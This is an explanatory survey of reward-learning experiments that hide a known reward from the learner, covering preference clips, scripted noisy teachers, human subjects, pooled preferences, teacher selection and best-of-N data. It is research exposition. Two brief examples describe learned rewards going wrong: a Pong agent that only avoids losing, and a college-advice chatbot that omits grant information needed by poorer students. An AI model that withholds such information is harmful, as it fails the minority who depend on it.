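Experimenters choose the teacher's reward and hide it from the learner, as in the example of Teachers A and B. Afterwards they compare what the learner recovered with the original. This check is impossible with an ordinary person, whose true utility function is unknown. The teacher can be a computer program or a person who has studied the reward beforehand.

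Experimenters usually compare the learned reward with the hidden reward indirectly. They train one agent on the learned reward and another on the hidden reward, score both by the hidden reward, and divide the first agent's score by the second's. A ratio of 1 means that learning the reward from answers did not lower the score on that task. Like regret, this ratio measures how a mismatch between the two rewards affects performance, not the mismatch itself.

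### From perfect teachers to scripted mistakes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this design to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The learner showed the teacher pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. In some runs the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with more hidden reward. The learner fitted a logit model to the teacher's choices, using neural networks to predict the reward at each step. The agent trained on these predictions while the learner continued to show the teacher new pairs.

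On eight robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the hidden reward. With 1,400 answers, they slightly outperformed the agents trained on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made training easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. A ratio above 1 can therefore mean that the learner recovered a different reward that was easier to learn from.

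In several of these tasks the episode normally ends when the robot falls over, so an agent could learn from the ending alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings to keep the reward hidden. They also found that when all the questions came at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

Human contractors then replaced the program as the teacher. On the robot tasks, their answers typically ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most of the seven Atari games, training on their answers worked about as well as training on the program's or slightly worse, and often only matched training on 40% fewer of the program's answers. Possible reasons for the gap include the contractors' mistakes, disagreements between them and the uneven pace of their work. *Reward learning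 from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later studied the effects of noisy labels in nine games.

To study one kind of error at a time, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote programs that err in specified ways.

| Scripted teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Picks with logit noise of scale 1 |
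| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |

Only the first of these teachers is perfect, and the others make different kinds of errors. The mistake teacher's consistent share is 0.8 if we count its errors as coming from coin flips. The stochastic teacher's reliability depends on the difference in total reward between the clips. It picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1 point, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. The myopic teacher makes the same errors every time. Suppose the only reward in one ten-step clip is 100 at the first step, and the only reward in another is 50 at the last step. The myopic teacher values the first clip at 100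 × 0.9⁹, or about 39, so it always prefers the second.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with each teacher on four tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, and often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. A likely reason is that the oracle reports a preference however small the difference in reward. If it always prefers a clip worth 64.1 points to one worth 64, a logit fit will exaggerate the difference, whereas a reported tie indicates that the two are close.

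The damage from a 10% error rate may be partly due to the learner's error model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the question. The learners in B-Pref used the logit formula without this allowance. At a noise scale of 1, that formula gives a teacher a 0.7% chance of choosing a clip that is 5 points worse, compared with 5.6% when the allowance is included. Without the allowance, the learner has to distort the rewards to account for a simple slip. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels, a standard remedy for noisy data, but it didn't help.

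Researchers still use these teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, adopts B-Pref's definitions. Other experiments have since replaced the single scripted teacher with people who know the reward, or with several teachers who differ.

### People who know the reward

A person who knows the reward may still judge a clip in a way that the learner's preference model doesn't predict. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to that model. Their subjects first learned the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The subjects then compared pairs of short routes. The learner received their answers but not the scoring rules.

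The experiments concern two of the accounts that Marklund and Van Roy compared. Suppose one route takes two moves towards the destination, while another takes two moves away from it and picks up a coin. The partial returns are −2 and −1, so someone who adds up the points shown prefers the second route. But that route leaves the vehicle four moves further from its destination. By cumulative advantage, which measures how far each move falls short of the best one, the first route is better by 3 points. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the shortfall "regret".)

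The 2025 version reported three ways to influence the answers. In the first, the screen showed each route's partial return or its shortfall. In the second, subjects learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. In the third, only the question changed, from which route subjects preferred to which had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". In 2026 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two experiments. In one, subjects were trained in the delivery game and then tested in a space game with different rewards. In the other, the question was changed in a version of the delivery game with tunnels, where a vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random.

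The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended account exactly, without any allowance for noise.

| Experiment | Intended account | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity shown | Cumulative advantage | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Cumulative advantage | 68.8% | 75.4% |
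| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Cumulative advantage | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question changed | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question changed | Cumulative advantage | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question changed, tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question changed, tunnels | Cumulative advantage | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The six increases of more than 6 points are statistically significant, and the other four changes are not. The change in expected return is the points in the clip plus the change in the points the player can expect afterward. It equals cumulative advantage when nothing is random, but not in the tunnel game.

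In all the control groups, cumulative advantage described people's answers better than partial return did, although most learning methods assume partial return. Even with the relevant number on the screen, about a quarter of the answers went against it. If those answers were random guesses, about as many other guesses would have agreed with the number by chance, so only about half of all answers would have consistently followed it. But nobody had told these subjects to use the number, so some of them may have been consistently following a different rule.

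A better fit didn't always lead to a better learned reward. Training people to use partial return raised agreement by 22 points in the original game, yet the rewards learned from their answers produced near-optimal behaviour less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to problems with identifying a reward from partial returns. In the space game, training in cumulative advantage improved the learned rewards without improving the fit. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten per group, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

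Training also makes it unclear whose preferences the learner recovers. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained in cumulative advantage. Training that makes people's answers easier to interpret can therefore make them less representative of what those people would have said without it. The difference did no harm in this experiment because the reward was fixed in advance.

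### Pooled teachers and the Borda count

Most learners combine answers from many people as if one teacher had given them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a logit model fitted this way ranks the options by their Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. An option's Borda count, a score taken from a voting rule, is the average probability that it wins against another option.

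Suppose an experimenter gives five travellers known utilities for three cities, all on one common scale.

| City | Utility for three travellers | Utility for two travellers | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Bangkok | 10 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |

Each traveller answers without mistakes. Cardiff has by far the highest average utility, and it beats each of the other cities by three votes to two. But all five travellers prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, which is enough to give Bangkok the highest Borda count. A logit fit to the pooled answers puts Bangkok first and predicts that it will beat Cardiff 58% of the time, though it wins only 40%. Sending everyone to Bangkok instead of Cardiff would lower average utility by 46 points.

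More answers would not help, because the three travellers would give the same answers if they valued Cardiff at 11 instead of 100. Cardiff's average utility would then be 6.6, and Bangkok would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Asking each traveller about lotteries would show whether that person values Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or far less, but it wouldn't put different people's utilities on a common scale. In this example, the experimenter supplied that scale.

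People can also manipulate the Borda count by answering strategically. If the three travellers who like Cardiff pretended to prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok's count would fall to 0.4 and Cardiff would come first.

Pooling is less of a problem when people's differences are unrelated to the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each option's utility varies around its average in the same way, and independently of the others, the fit generally ranks the options correctly. It goes wrong when a minority cares much more about one option than everyone else does. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a few students badly need.

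One experiment tested the theory on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility is still the number. The teacher knows which it is when answering, but the learner doesn't. As the theory predicts, the fitted utilities closely followed the Borda count instead of the average utility. The option at 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count is only equal to that of the option at 0.45. A learner that chose the option with the highest fitted utility would therefore pick one just below 0.8 and get about 0.2 less utility on average than the option at 1 provides.

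Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In the simulation, this method correctly found wide ranges above 0.8. They also tried it on a public dataset in which some people judged chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the options explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined. A learner can use such a drop as a warning, although it doesn't show which people disagree or why.

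### Choosing whom to ask

Teachers who share the same utilities may differ in reliability. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can choose which teacher to ask. In the paper's main example, a program recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1, but the program doesn't know these values. It can ask one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors' sensitivities, the inverse of the noise scale σ, are 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first answers at random and the third is almost never wrong.

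One conference offers 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average value of 6.6. Another offers 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The third professor can't help the program decide which conference is better, because he or she would prefer applications to benchmarks either way. Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisier teacher can be more informative here, because how often the teacher errs depends on the size of the gap between the two values.

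This is partly true. A professor with a sensitivity of 0.5 would prefer applications to benchmarks 82% of the time if applications were worth 8 and 62% of the time if they were worth 6. It would take about 54 answers to tell the two cases apart with a 5% risk of error. For the second professor, with a sensitivity of 0.01, the figures are 50.7% and 50.2%, and it would take about 108,000 answers. This inference, like any from error rates, also depends on the logit formula being right.

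In simulations with 20 problems of this kind, the program had 1,000 steps and used each one either to recommend a conference or to ask a professor. Programs that chose both when to ask and whom to ask earned more than programs that chose only when to ask and were assigned a random professor. The programs with random professors typically failed to identify the best conference. Choosing both also earned more than following a fixed schedule that gathered answers first and acted on them later. However, the fixed schedule always consulted the second professor, whose answers are barely better than a coin toss. The comparison with random professors is therefore better evidence for the value of choosing whom to ask.

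### Choosing which options to compare

Even a perfect teacher's answers can produce different utilities depending on how the learner picks the comparisons. Developers of language models often generate N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the scores that a logit fit then recovers. The result is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw. The score of response y is

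ln[(F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ)/p(y)] + a constant,

where p(y) is the probability of generating y, F(y) is the probability of generating a response at most as good as y, and F⁻(y) is the probability of generating a worse one. The hidden reward enters this formula only through the ranking.

The next table gives the formula's scores for W, X, Y and Z, rescaled so that W is 0 and Z is 1.

| How the responses arise | Learned utility of X | Learned utility of Y |
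|---|---|---|
| All four equally likely, N = 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| All four equally likely, N = 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| W 70%, the others 10% each, N = 2 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Teacher A and Teacher B would produce the same table because they rank the four outcomes identically. With N at 8, the learned utilities are almost exactly Teacher B's, even if Teacher A made the judgments. This match is a coincidence of the chosen rewards, but a learner that treated the numbers as the teacher's utilities would choose X over a 40% chance of Z, as Teacher B does. The third case changes only how often the model generates W, not the teacher.

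Developers usually take the rejected response from the same batch of N. The better response then wins every comparison, so the logit fit has no best solution unless the learner limits the size of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with this limit, the result approaches the simpler case as N grows.

N also affects how quickly the learner finds the right order. A larger N widens the gaps between scores, which makes them easier to detect, but almost every comparison then involves one of the best responses, leaving few between middling ones. In simulations, a larger N gave better accuracy when comparisons were scarce. With 8,192 comparisons or more, an N of 2 did at least as well, and with about 131,000 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than an N of 8.

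A test with real prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B, using an existing reward model as the hidden reward, showed only part of this pattern. Larger batches helped when there were few comparisons, and their advantage faded as the number grew, but small batches never did better. However, 8,192 comparisons from batches of 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 from batches of 16, with half as many generated responses.

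Coverage also matters when the comparisons come from existing datasets. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested it on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback. An existing reward model again supplied the test answers. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% with SHP, and 74% to 75% with the two safety datasets. By the paper's measure, the safety datasets covered the differences that mattered in the test much less well than the other two. The datasets also differ in who supplied the labels, so coverage may not explain the whole gap.

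The same paper shows that a logit model fits such data exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. If developers create each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the formula may fail.

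### Which experiments involve lotteries

The clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments and in B-Pref show events that have already happened, so the teacher never chooses between gambles. Clips can reveal how far apart rewards are, because each clip may contain several rewards. A teacher who prefers a clip with three Xs to a clip with one Y shows that three times the reward for X exceeds the reward for Y. But if Teacher A cares about the total reward and Teacher B cares about its square root, they rank clips the same way. A learner could therefore recover the hidden reward from either teacher's answers without discovering that B avoids risk.

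The tunnel experiment is the only human study that involves chance, and the wording of its question matters. Suppose one clip shows a driver who gambles on a 40% chance of Z and wins, and another shows a driver who takes X. Both teachers choose the first clip when asked which result is better. When asked which decision was better, A chooses the gamble whether it wins or loses, and B chooses X either way. Only the question about decisions reveals their attitudes to risk. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a good decision as one that maximises expected points, so a subject who understood the tunnels perfectly but disliked risk would count as not fitting the account.

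In the simulation with options above 0.8, chance determines the utility, but the teacher knows the result before answering. In the study of teacher selection, each conference is a lottery over types of paper, but the professors compare only the types. If the odds were known, the program could ask the third professor to choose between the two conferences, and one answer would almost certainly show which was better.

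The simulations by Chen and Liu and by Helzner combine known utilities with choices between lotteries. Their simulated choosers err according to the formula that the learner assumes, so these tests don't show how well the methods handle other kinds of errors, such as those of B-Pref's myopic teacher. The 2022 network experiment involved no lotteries.

A direct test of the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale could use scripted versions of Teachers A and B that reverse 10% of their answers. The learner could not tell the teachers apart using only comparisons of sure outcomes. If it instead asked the teacher three times to choose between X and a 40% chance of Z, and went with the majority answer, it would identify the teacher correctly about 97% of the time.
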